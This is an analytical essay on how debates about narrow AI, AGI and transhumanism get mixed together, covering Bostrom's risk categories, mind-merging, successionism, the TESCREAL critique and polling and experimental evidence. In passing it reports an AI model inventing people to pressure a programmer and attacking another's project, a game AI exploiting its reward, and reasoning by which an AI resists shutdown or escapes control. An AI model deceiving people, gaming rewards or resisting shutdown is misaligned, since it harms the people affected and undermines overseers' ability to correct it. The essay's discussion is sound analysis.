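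Delaying enhancement has risks too. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), argue that holding back cognitive enhancement would slow the research needed to develop moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu had already denied wanting a halt, and asked why people couldn't pursue both kinds of enhancement. Bostrom and Ord add that smarter people would be better at stopping pandemics and spotting unforeseen dangers. In any case, a child born this year with a few extra IQ points won't be designing weapons or vaccines for at least two decades, and the dangers Persson and Savulescu describe, which include misuse of AI, could arrive well before then.

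### Competition could remove what people value

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes a disaster that could happen without anyone intending harm. If people can copy and edit minds, the kinds of mind that earn and reproduce most will become the most common, whether or not their lives are worth living.

People spend a lot of time on music, jokes, friendship and play. These may have helped our ancestors survive or attract mates, but they might be a waste of time for an uploaded worker that can copy itself in minutes. Suppose two populations start out the same size. One spends some of its income on enjoying life and grows by 2% a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 3%. After 500 years, the people who enjoy life make up less than 1% of the total.

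In a worse version, uploads find it cheaper to replace parts of their own minds with standard modules bought from specialists. A mind might replace its arithmetic first, then its planning, and eventually whatever made it conscious. The result could be a rich and technically advanced society with no one conscious to enjoy it. This would be an existential catastrophe even if no one had died violently and every step had been profitable.

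A small, happy minority could survive for a very long time, even as its share shrank, if the rest respected its property. Like the human owners in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, it would depend on institutions that no longer need it. The argument also relies on uploading, since ordinary human generations are too slow for this sort of competition, and on minds being easy to copy and rearrange.

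Bostrom proposed a remedy he called a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. It could tax the joyless competitors or limit how fast they multiply. National governments couldn't easily do this alone, because a country that protected leisure would fall behind one that didn't. But a body that could control evolution everywhere could also impose a permanent tyranny, with no rival power to oppose it.

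## Where do AGI and transhumanism meet?

AGI and transhumanism share some of their early writers. Some technologists now hope to survive AGI by merging with it, and others think people should make way for it. The two subjects also overlap in mind uploading. An uploaded worker who edits away their own consciousness to win contracts is hard to classify as a case of AGI or of transhumanism, because an upload would be software and also, perhaps, a former person.

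### A definition with posthumans in it

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted existential disasters into four classes, which make clear what he meant by the loss of humanity's potential:

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Someone releases an engineered virus |
| Crunch | People survive but can never become posthuman | A world government stops technological progress for good |
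| Shriek | Posthumans arrive, but only a narrow and mostly undesirable kind | One upload makes itself superintelligent and stops anyone else from following |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses nearly everything people value | Competition rewards minds that don't enjoy anything |

Bostrom used the idea of posthumans to define three of his four categories of existential risk. If people lived on Earth for a million years, healthy and at peace but unable to become posthuman, he would count that as an existential disaster, of the kind he called a "crunch". He also considered whether a smooth transition that came eighty years late should count as one, since almost everyone now alive would miss it, but he left the question open.

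A badly programmed superintelligence appears twice in his lists, as a bang and as a shriek. In the bang, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. A person doesn't have to want posthumans to think this is bad. The shriek can also be described without posthumans, as people permanently losing their say over the future to a machine with the wrong goals. The earlier argument about loss of control doesn't mention posthumans either.

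The worry is also older than the organised transhumanist movement. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

The posthuman premise matters much more when people choose a remedy. Suppose a permanent ban on AGI would keep humanity as it is, a future with a value of 1, while building AGI now would have a 10% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise lead to a posthuman future. If the posthuman future is worth no more than the present one, the ban is better, with an expected value of 1 against at most 0.9. If it is worth 100 times as much, building AGI is better, with an expected value of 90 against 1, and would still be better if the chance of extinction were 98%.

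The same premise also supports waiting. If waiting fifty years would cut the risk from 10% to 1%, waiting scores 99 and building now scores 90. Bostrom made this point in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), calculating that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. So a transhumanist who believes these numbers should want a long pause but fear a permanent ban, whereas someone happy with human beings as they are could accept either.

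This disagreement came up again in October 2026, when Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate about superintelligence. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes a passage in which Alexander wanted to give scientists time to make superintelligence safe but rejected a permanent ban, because it would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Anyone might worry about an early grave, but only people who think humanity ought to grow into something else would see a permanent childhood as a problem.

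Bostrom later dropped posthumans from his definitions. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) instead uses "technological maturity", meaning roughly the greatest control over nature that anyone could achieve. A civilisation could in principle reach that point without changing its members' bodies, though Bostrom plainly didn't expect this.

### Would merging keep people in control?

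In 2017 Sam Altman wrote a blog post, *The Merge*, about people and machines becoming one. He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley for when this would happen fell between 2025 and 2075, but he thought it had already begun, because phones and social media feeds were directing what people did and how they felt. He wrote that it might continue through electrodes in the brain, or just through very close friendships with chatbots. Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and machines would do better as one team. Otherwise, people might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer, loads the main software and hands over control.

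Altman still uses the idea of merging. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them, which The Nation (2026) contrasts with the 2017 post. The two are easier to reconcile than this contrast suggests, because Altman had offered merging as the alternative to replacement.

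In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Ray Kurzweil expects AI to match people by 2029. He also expects that during the 2030s tiny robots in the bloodstream, which do not exist today, will connect brains to computers in the cloud, and that by 2045 people will be a million times more intelligent.

Musk's case for Neuralink depends on speed. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports that in 2018 he said people must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. He has often argued that a phone already makes its owner a kind of cyborg, but that typing with two thumbs is a slow way to send information. In his view, a fast enough connection would let people keep up with AI and stay in control.

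Thumbs don't seem to be what slows people down, which weakens this argument. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, while people think and act at only about 10. A good typist manages 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, and each character of English carries about one bit because the letters are so predictable. Video-game players and memory champions have similar rates. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would also communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well.

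Even a much faster reader would have trouble supervising AI. If 1,000 agents each write 3,000 words a minute and their supervisor reads 250, the supervisor sees one word in 12,000. An implant that made reading ten times faster would raise this to one in 1,200. The supervisor could ask another AI for a summary, but could read it just as well on a screen, without the implant.

Understanding is a bigger problem than reading speed. In July 2026 Musk compared the coming gap between AI and people to the one between people and chimpanzees, and said it was "hard to imagine that the chimpanzee would be in charge", according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*. He expected people to lose meaningful control within about ten years. If the comparison is right, a faster link won't help, because people still won't understand the AI's work well enough to check it.

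Kurzweil's version partly avoids this objection because he wants to add thinking power, not just a faster connection. But if a person became a million times more intelligent this way, the original brain would do about a millionth of the thinking. Whether the combined mind still wanted what the person had wanted would depend on the machine part's goals, so the misalignment problem would remain. Altman's "one team" raises the same problem. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, pointed out that Altman assumed the machines would want to bring us with them.

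A link that can write to the brain also gives a misaligned AI a new way to control people. The Parkinson's patient whose stimulator made him manic shows a fairly crude device can already change how someone thinks. Stuart Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake somewhere.

The policy writer Dean Ball disagrees. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, he finds it hard to see how people will keep their grasp on the world unless humans and machines merge faster. That could be true in a modest sense, since implants might one day help people learn faster or stay employable. But merging keeps people in control of a superintelligence only if someone has already given the machine part the right goals, and in that case people have much less need to merge.

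### Making way for the machines

In Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres argues that even a successful merge, the outcome Altman considers good, would be a disaster because it would end our species. Whether it would do so depends on what happens to people who decline to merge, and on whether someone who uploads their mind survives, which philosophers dispute. Other writers are more open about wanting digital minds to take over. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as humanity's heirs in *Mind Children* (1988), a view now called successionism.

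Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error training behind many AI systems, has argued that succession from humans to AI is inevitable. He reasons that nobody can stop the research because nobody speaks for humanity as a whole. He expects researchers to eventually work out how intelligence works and not to stop at the human level. Over time, he argues, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton thinks people should prepare for this and not fear it.

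The first step is weak, because countries can restrict a technology without a world government. They have agreed to ban biological weapons and blinding lasers, though not every country has kept to the ban on biological weapons. Even if succession were inevitable, it could still be bad, as death is.

Successionists also argue on moral grounds that if future minds were kind, happy and creative, it shouldn't matter that they were made of silicon. The physicist Max Tegmark recounts in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring people. Page was partly right, since a mind's material seems a poor reason to ignore its suffering. But someone can believe that digital minds deserve good lives and still object to being replaced by them. The successors might also turn out not to be conscious, like the uploads in Bostrom's worst case.

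Musk used to be on the other side of this argument. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* takes that post as its starting point. On October 5, 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

Gary Marcus called Musk's post terrifying and concluded that the world's richest man was ready to replace people with machines. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, also read it as a claim that humanity was building its successor species. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) called it successionism. The magazine asked xAI whether this was company policy but got no immediate response. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence*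 (2026) was milder, saying that Musk had recast his old warning but was still concerned about safety.

The post is a little less dramatic in context. *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Musk had announced the day before that he preferred the name "SI" to "AI" and would rename one of his companies to match. The bootloader post replied to a user who pointed out that Musk had been calling AI "SI" in 2014, so it partly referred to his own old tweet.

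It wasn't an isolated remark, though. In February, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. On December 1, however, Musk said he wanted both humanity and AI to develop, and that AI favourable to people could help them do so, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026). He seems to expect people to lose control and to hope that they will do well anyway, and he has not proposed getting rid of them.

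Torres distinguishes replacing people from disempowering them, and objects to both. The example of disempowerment is *AI 2040*, a scenario co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which people make superintelligence trustworthy and then willingly hand it all the power. Torres replies that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want this, and that trying to do it anyway could start a war. Torres means this as a prediction and supports no response beyond debate and persuasion. Torres cites no survey of what people want, and most have probably never considered the question. But the objection about consent doesn't require unanimous opposition, because a handover would be irreversible and a large minority could reasonably refuse to let a few companies decide for them.

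### Is it all one ideology?

Torres sees a single outlook behind merging, succession and much of the work on AI safety. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru named it TESCREAL, after seven movements. Transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and longtermism were mentioned earlier. The others are cosmism, the hope of spreading through space and re-engineering the universe; rationalism, an online community devoted to better reasoning; and effective altruism, the effort to use evidence to do the most good.

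In the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, Gebru and Torres argue that these movements grew out of early twentieth-century eugenics and now drive the race to build AGI. Jaiswal (2025) makes clear in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, that Gebru and Torres don't think everyone in the race believes in these movements, and that they accept many AI workers may not know of the connection.

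Some of their evidence concerns people. Bostrom took part in the extropian movement, co-founded the transhumanist association and helped to found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Goertzel, who popularised the term "AGI", also wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. The investor Marc Andreessen accepted the label, and his Twitter profile for a time included the word "TESCREAList", according to Truthdig.

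Other evidence concerns early funding. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru points out that Musk and Peter Thiel funded DeepMind, and that Anthropic got most of its early money from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud. This is good evidence about how the companies began, but it explains less about the race today, since Anthropic has raised far more from companies such as Amazon and Google, which have ordinary commercial reasons to invest.

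The evidence on eugenics is mixed. Huxley was president of the Eugenics Society, and Bostrom apologised in 2023 for a racist email he had sent to an extropian mailing list in 1996. Globaia's summary of the paper also describes a score that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for rating people, under which a candidate with an IQ of 100 would have lost points.

Gebru and Torres also cite Bostrom's 2002 paper for listing "dysgenic" pressures as an existential risk. The worry was that if clever people keep having fewer children than others, humanity might evolve to be less intelligent. Bostrom listed this as a possible "crunch", but noted that IQ scores had been rising and thought evolution was much too slow for the problem to matter.

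An idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Galton also developed the statistics of correlation, which medical researchers are right to keep using. The score is more relevant than Huxley's presidency because it concerns how a present-day organisation considered treating people. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, extends the charge to the whole movement to build AGI, arguing that old prejudices have led the movement to build systems that harm marginalised groups. Establishing this would require tracing particular harms to particular beliefs, because a badly chosen target can cause the same kind of harm without any ideology, as the biased hospital program described earlier shows.

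Like Relins and Birks, Gebru and Torres think nobody can properly test a system without a defined purpose, so they want researchers to build systems that have one. This is their best argument, and it doesn't depend on eugenics.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan agrees with the TESCREAL thesis that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely notice, for example that human minds aren't unique and that intelligences descended from us should spread to the stars. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions about elections and free speech, and they are still different parties. Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them, when an effective altruist may well worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

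Brennan's best example is the disagreement between Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist community. Andreessen thinks delaying AI will cause deaths, while Yudkowsky thinks building it will kill everyone. Torres had already answered this at the Truthdig event, saying that the two camps want the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That may be true, but it is a very large difference, because it leads them to disagree about whether anyone should build AGI.

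Brennan also attacks Torres's politics, quoting a call to "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" and asking what would happen to premature babies who need incubators. It's a fair question, but the answer doesn't affect whether the seven movements belong together. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius asked Torres a more useful question, how many people really accept the whole bundle.

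The label also has critics on the left. Eli Sennesh and the technoprogressive James Hughes argued in 2023 that it hides a long tradition of left-wing futurism. In October 2026, Torres was still calling both Yudkowsky and Alexander "pro-extinctionist" because they would eventually welcome digital successors.

### Four combinations

Support for AGI and support for transhumanism don't always go together. People have supported both, neither, only AGI, or only transhumanism, although one of these four positions is rare.

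| | For human enhancement | Against human enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| **For building AGI** | Sam Altman | Stuart Russell in 2019 (nearest fit) |
| **Against building AGI** | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Émile P. Torres |

Altman runs a company that set out to build AGI, co-founded Merge Labs, and in 2017 called a merge of humans and machines "probably our best-case scenario". According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. At the Truthdig event, Torres described transhumanism as a version of eugenics. Torres objects to the project of creating posthumans, which doesn't imply an objection to every minor enhancement.

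Russell fits his cell only loosely. In *Human Compatible* he wanted researchers to keep developing very capable general machines, but to make them unsure of what people want so that they would accept correction. He dismissed brain surgery as a way to keep up with AI, but he didn't condemn enhancement in general. In October 2025 he also signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The position itself is consistent, since someone can want machines to do the hard work so that people can stay as they are. It may be rare because people who object to redesigning human beings often distrust AGI for similar reasons, while people excited about AGI usually look forward to what it could do for their own bodies.

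Yudkowsky and Soares show most clearly that the two questions are separate. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for an international halt to work on superintelligence but favour research into making people more intelligent. They hope that cleverer people could solve the alignment problem, which they think is beyond present researchers. Persson and Savulescu feared that cleverer people would build more destructive weapons, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the greater danger is a machine that doesn't start out with human values.

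Yudkowsky also changed his mind about building superintelligence. He was an extropian in the 1990s, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build one himself. Within a few years he came to think it might destroy humanity. He stopped supporting building it quickly but remained a transhumanist, and he would still welcome superintelligence if people learned to make it safe.

His plan with Soares would require a halt of more than twenty years, because embryo selection offers only small gains so far and the children would have to grow up before they could help. The halt could be shorter if someone found a way to make adults much cleverer, but that may be difficult because many of the genes that affect intelligence probably act while the brain is still growing.

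## What goes wrong when the three are discussed as one?

People who argue about narrow AI, AGI or transhumanism often answer a question about one with evidence about another. Even careful academics do this, as do television guests. How much damage this does is harder to establish.

### Changing what "AI" means

On *The Daily Show*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent", the first technology able to make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replied that AI is a tool. Both can point to good examples. Mythos 5 invented several people to put pressure on a programmer, while AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins. "AI is an agent" is true of some systems, so speakers have to say which ones they mean.

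Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) point out in *Method, Mind, and Morality* that even on social media, "AI" can mean the program that chooses which posts people see, a fake account that writes posts, or a subject people post about. Rehak calls the loosest usage "Zeitgeist AI", which covers anything from statistics and apps to robots and the internet. A German report on public administration found in 2022 that many projects described as AI were ordinary software.

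The word "superhuman" causes similar trouble. At a conference in September 2023, the philosopher Shannon Vallor asked Yoshua Bengio why he kept using it for machines that have no consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence. Vallor's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy, which even a pocket calculator has, from being more than human. Vallor is right that the word invites confusion, and agrees with Bengio that powerful, unreliable systems need better control. But Bengio's warning is about what machines can do, so their lack of empathy doesn't count against it.

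Rehak's argument that AI systems aren't agents goes wrong because the meaning of "AGI" changes halfway through. Written out, it runs roughly like this:

1. An AGI would have consciousness, motivation and emotions.
2. No existing system has these, so no existing system is an AGI.
3. As long as there is no AGI, what AI systems do is mainly the result of their makers' design decisions.
4. So existing AI systems are tools, and only the organisations behind them are agents.

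The first two steps are consistent under Rehak's definition. The argument fails at step 3, where "AGI" has to mean a machine whose behaviour its makers didn't choose. Such a machine need not feel anything. OpenAI didn't choose the abilities that surprised it in GPT-4, and as far as anyone knows, nobody at Anthropic wanted Mythos 5 to attack a stranger's project.

Rehak does count random factors and errors among the results of design. Step 3 then holds, but the conclusion becomes much less reassuring, because a system that escaped human control through a design error would still be a "tool". Rehak mainly wants to hold companies responsible for what their systems do. They can be held responsible without this argument, just as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite whatever the dog intended.

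### Carrying over a safety record

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that AI is like any other technology, in that engineers develop it gradually, test it before they use it, and keep adjusting it to make it safer. An earlier chapter describes how such efforts helped reduce deaths from car crashes, plane crashes and accidents at work.

The record is real, but it comes from machines that do one kind of job and can't resist repair. If a system completes 1,000 independent trials without an accident, we can be 95% confident that its accident rate is below about 3 in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of 1,000 clean trials would be about 5% (0.997^1,000). This estimate holds only if future trials are like the past ones. Waymo's excellent record on city streets didn't predict what its cars would do in closed freeway lanes, even though the same company's software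 was doing the same job. Users can give a general-purpose model a job that nobody has tested.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the related argument in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and would turn off the computers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion, so people should intervene before anyone builds one. People can turn off a trading program because it can't persuade them not to. Schmidt seems to have changed his mind by 2023, when he warned of existential risk from the misuse of AI.

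Pinker's answer to the idea of an unstoppable "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". Many of the people he disagrees with also want nobody to build one.

Enthusiasts carry over the benefits of narrow AI to AGI in the same way. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) draws on the work of the linguist Emily Bender, who complains that people use the benefits of well-scoped tools to justify building "everything machines". The Swedish breast-screening trial is good evidence for software that reads mammograms, but it provides very little evidence about whether an AGI would cure cancer, let alone whether it would be safe.

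### Judging a warning by who gives it

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) criticises research on existential risk largely by pointing to its links with transhumanism, longtermism and the technology industry, as do critics who use the TESCREAL label. Grba notes that for many people the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks". According to *Big bang, low bar*, the *Washington Post* in 2023 quoted critics who said warnings about AI "sound closer to a religion than research". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 papers on existential risk from AI, mention other critics who see the idea of uncontrollable AI as a political manoeuvre by advocates of human enhancement and their allies.

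Bostrom's transhumanism may explain why the far future interests him, but it has no bearing on the argument that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee while it's off. Motives do matter when someone asks us to take a number on trust. If a researcher says there's a 10% chance of extinction and can't explain where the figure came from, it's reasonable to ask what the researcher believes and who pays them.

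Grba also argues that software pursuing a fixed goal has no reason to invent the concept of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. I. J. Good's successors answer that a machine might seek power as a means to some other goal, as Russell's coffee robot does. Grba's objection therefore fails, but it is the right kind of objection because readers can assess it without knowing anyone's beliefs.

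Sorting people by ideology also leads to clear mistakes. Margaryan groups Harari's warning with a view "associated with longtermism and transhumanism", although Harari warned in *Homo Deus* (2016) about what could happen to everyone else if a rich few upgraded themselves. Bareis and colleagues write that the ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda into the centre of American policymaking. This is nearly the opposite of what happened, since Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of slowing AI down, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

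### Treating every product as a step towards the end

*Three AI Futures*, an essay in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, borrows a four-level scale of automation from a book by S. M. Sohn. At the lowest level, AI helps people with their jobs. At the next three levels, it takes over whole business processes, then companies, and finally government. The essay places the spam filters of the 1990s at the lowest level, along with Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered advice to Microsoft Office users.

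The essay's evidence for the upper levels is much weaker than their names suggest. Its evidence for AI running companies is customer-service chatbots that can't handle anything unusual. Its evidence for AI running governments is online misinformation, "social credit" systems and bills thousands of pages long, but people write those bills and run those systems. Microsoft also dropped Clippy because users hated it, so that step didn't lead to anything further.

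The essay does make a serious point: people could lose control to automated systems without anyone building an AGI. But a ladder only puts things in order, without showing that one causes the next. Kulveit and colleagues made a better case by explaining what would drive the process.

Altman has made a more optimistic version of the same mistake. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes his June 2025 announcement that "the takeoff has started", to which he added that it was so far much less weird than it seemed it should be. If both a strange year and an ordinary one count as signs of takeoff, neither is evidence for it.

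Some products bring AGI closer. Chatbot subscriptions help pay for the next model, and developers learn from users' requests what to improve. Most spam filters don't contribute to AGI in this way, and a hearing aid that uses a neural network isn't a first step toward merging humans with machines.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics of the existential-risk debate often say it distracts from problems such as biased software and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments took place in February 2024 (3,000 Americans), May (1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons) and June (4,800 Americans).

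Participants in the three treatment groups each saw five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

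These are the effects of reading the existential-risk headlines. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
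| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 change looks like distraction, and it just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The larger June experiment found a small change in the opposite direction, and people in every group in that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The paper's title slightly overstates the findings, since the results for immediate harms were mixed, but if the headlines had a large distracting effect on readers, these experiments would probably have found it.

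The experiments can't settle what happens over years of news coverage or inside institutions. A voter can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliamentary committee can hold hearings on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was also cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

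Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that warnings about extinction had distracted institutions, and found little. While the warnings were in the news, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Google searches related to AI ethics held steady or rose, and organisations in the field kept their funding. This evidence is suggestive, but nobody knows what would have happened without the warnings. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's contributors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to reduce existential risk.

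Warning about extinction may not even be a very good way to get attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting public action. People become more concerned when they hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health.

All of this concerns distraction, not confusion. A person can know how AGI differs from a spam filter and still spend too much time thinking about one of them. Researchers could measure the damage confusion does by explaining the three ideas to half of a group, showing everyone the same debate, and comparing how well the two halves judged the arguments. Nobody seems to have done this. The errors are easy to document, but the claim that they have made policy worse is still mostly assertion.

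### What do people think the words mean?

An April 2026 YouGov poll gives some evidence of how well people understand the terms. It found that 34% of Americans knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model", and 48% weren't sure. Among people who used AI every day, only 41% got it right. This is a weak test of understanding, since people can understand a technology without knowing what its abbreviation stands for.

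In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked Americans which technologies used AI. Most picked driverless cars and social robots, but fewer than half picked Google Search or Netflix's recommendations. People had been using narrow AI for years without thinking of it as AI, presumably because it didn't look like a robot.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) asked Americans to define AI in their own words. Older people and those who knew more about AI tended to use words such as "artificial" and "fast", while younger people and those who knew less preferred "smart" and "intelligent". *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) suggests that some people who object to AI making decisions may be imagining an autonomous general intelligence, when the system in question is a statistical model. That would matter a great deal for interpreting opinion polls, but the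 researchers didn't test it.

Experts also talk past one another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the assumption that the warnings were only about language models. Another answered that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all". These two may not disagree, because someone can fear a future system without expecting it to be a language model.

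People can tell the categories apart when someone explains them. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults, described "Expert-level AI" and "Superhuman AI" before asking about each. Some 56% thought companies should never build expert-level AI, or should build it only after confirming that people could control it, and 64% thought the same about superhuman AI.

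The poll also scored each person out of 16 on their knowledge of what AI can already do. Among people with high scores, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. So fear of superintelligence doesn't seem to come mainly from ignorance about current systems. But 46% of people who rated themselves advanced or expert users supported unrestricted development.

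The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, called it the first large public survey of American attitudes to the systems people often call AGI and superintelligence. Because the poll gave respondents definitions, it can't show what they thought those words meant beforehand. The descriptions also weren't entirely neutral, since they included many researchers' view that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks.

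In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked the same group of Americans about AI and human enhancement. It found that 46% thought widespread police use of face recognition would be good for society, but only 13% thought so of brain chips that let people process information faster. People evidently don't hold a single opinion about all futuristic technologies, whatever words they use for them.

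### Is "AGI" itself the distraction?

Some critics think that distinguishing AGI more carefully would only make things worse, because the idea itself is at fault. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy, makes this case in *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025). He argues that machines get their goals from people. When OpenAI's racing boat drove in circles collecting points, it was following a badly designed reward, which its designers could change. He would rather governments dealt with particular uses of AI, in fields such as medicine or copyright, under the rules for those fields.

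The boat example offers little comfort, because the argument for loss of control only requires a machine to learn the wrong purposes, as the boat did, not to invent its own. The boat was easy to correct because it was a program in a game and couldn't do anything else. Mueller's point about particular uses is stronger, since a hospital needs rules for software that reads scans whether or not anyone builds an AGI.

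The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, is more interested in who gains from talk of AGI than in whether AGI is possible. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its best example is Schmidt again, who in 2025 dismissed worries about the harm data centres do to the climate. He argued that people weren't organised well enough to solve climate change anyway, so it was better to build the data centres and let AI solve it. If AGI will fix everything, no present harm can count against building it, and people who argue this don't have to explain how AGI would fix anything.

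AI Now thinks warnings about extinction have much the same effect as promises of utopia, because both make AI look immensely powerful and encourage countries to race. Hoes and Gilardi's results give this a little support, since the frightening headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm. Leach's study of six US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 supports AI Now's complaint about who gets heard, since the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. But a count of witnesses can't show what the senators would have done if they had heard from other people.

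Swoboda and colleagues respond to the claim about investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to 25.2 billion dollars, and they argue that the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT's release impressed investors. The release also made more people worry about extinction, so funding and worry could have risen together without either causing the other. They add that technology executives were powerful long before anyone asked them about existential risk, and that executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products.

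AI Now also relies on a poll of AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That forecast is already old. Tech Policy Press reports that 77% of those polled would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue AGI directly, but this is a preference that someone who expects AGI next year could share.

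Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* objects to the politics of dismissing AGI, arguing that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and so leaves the right to decide what to do about it. This is a particular problem for AI Now, which says AGI would concentrate power in a few companies. If it would, people who worry about concentrated power have a strong reason to plan for AGI, even if they consider it unlikely.

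### Other ways to divide the subject

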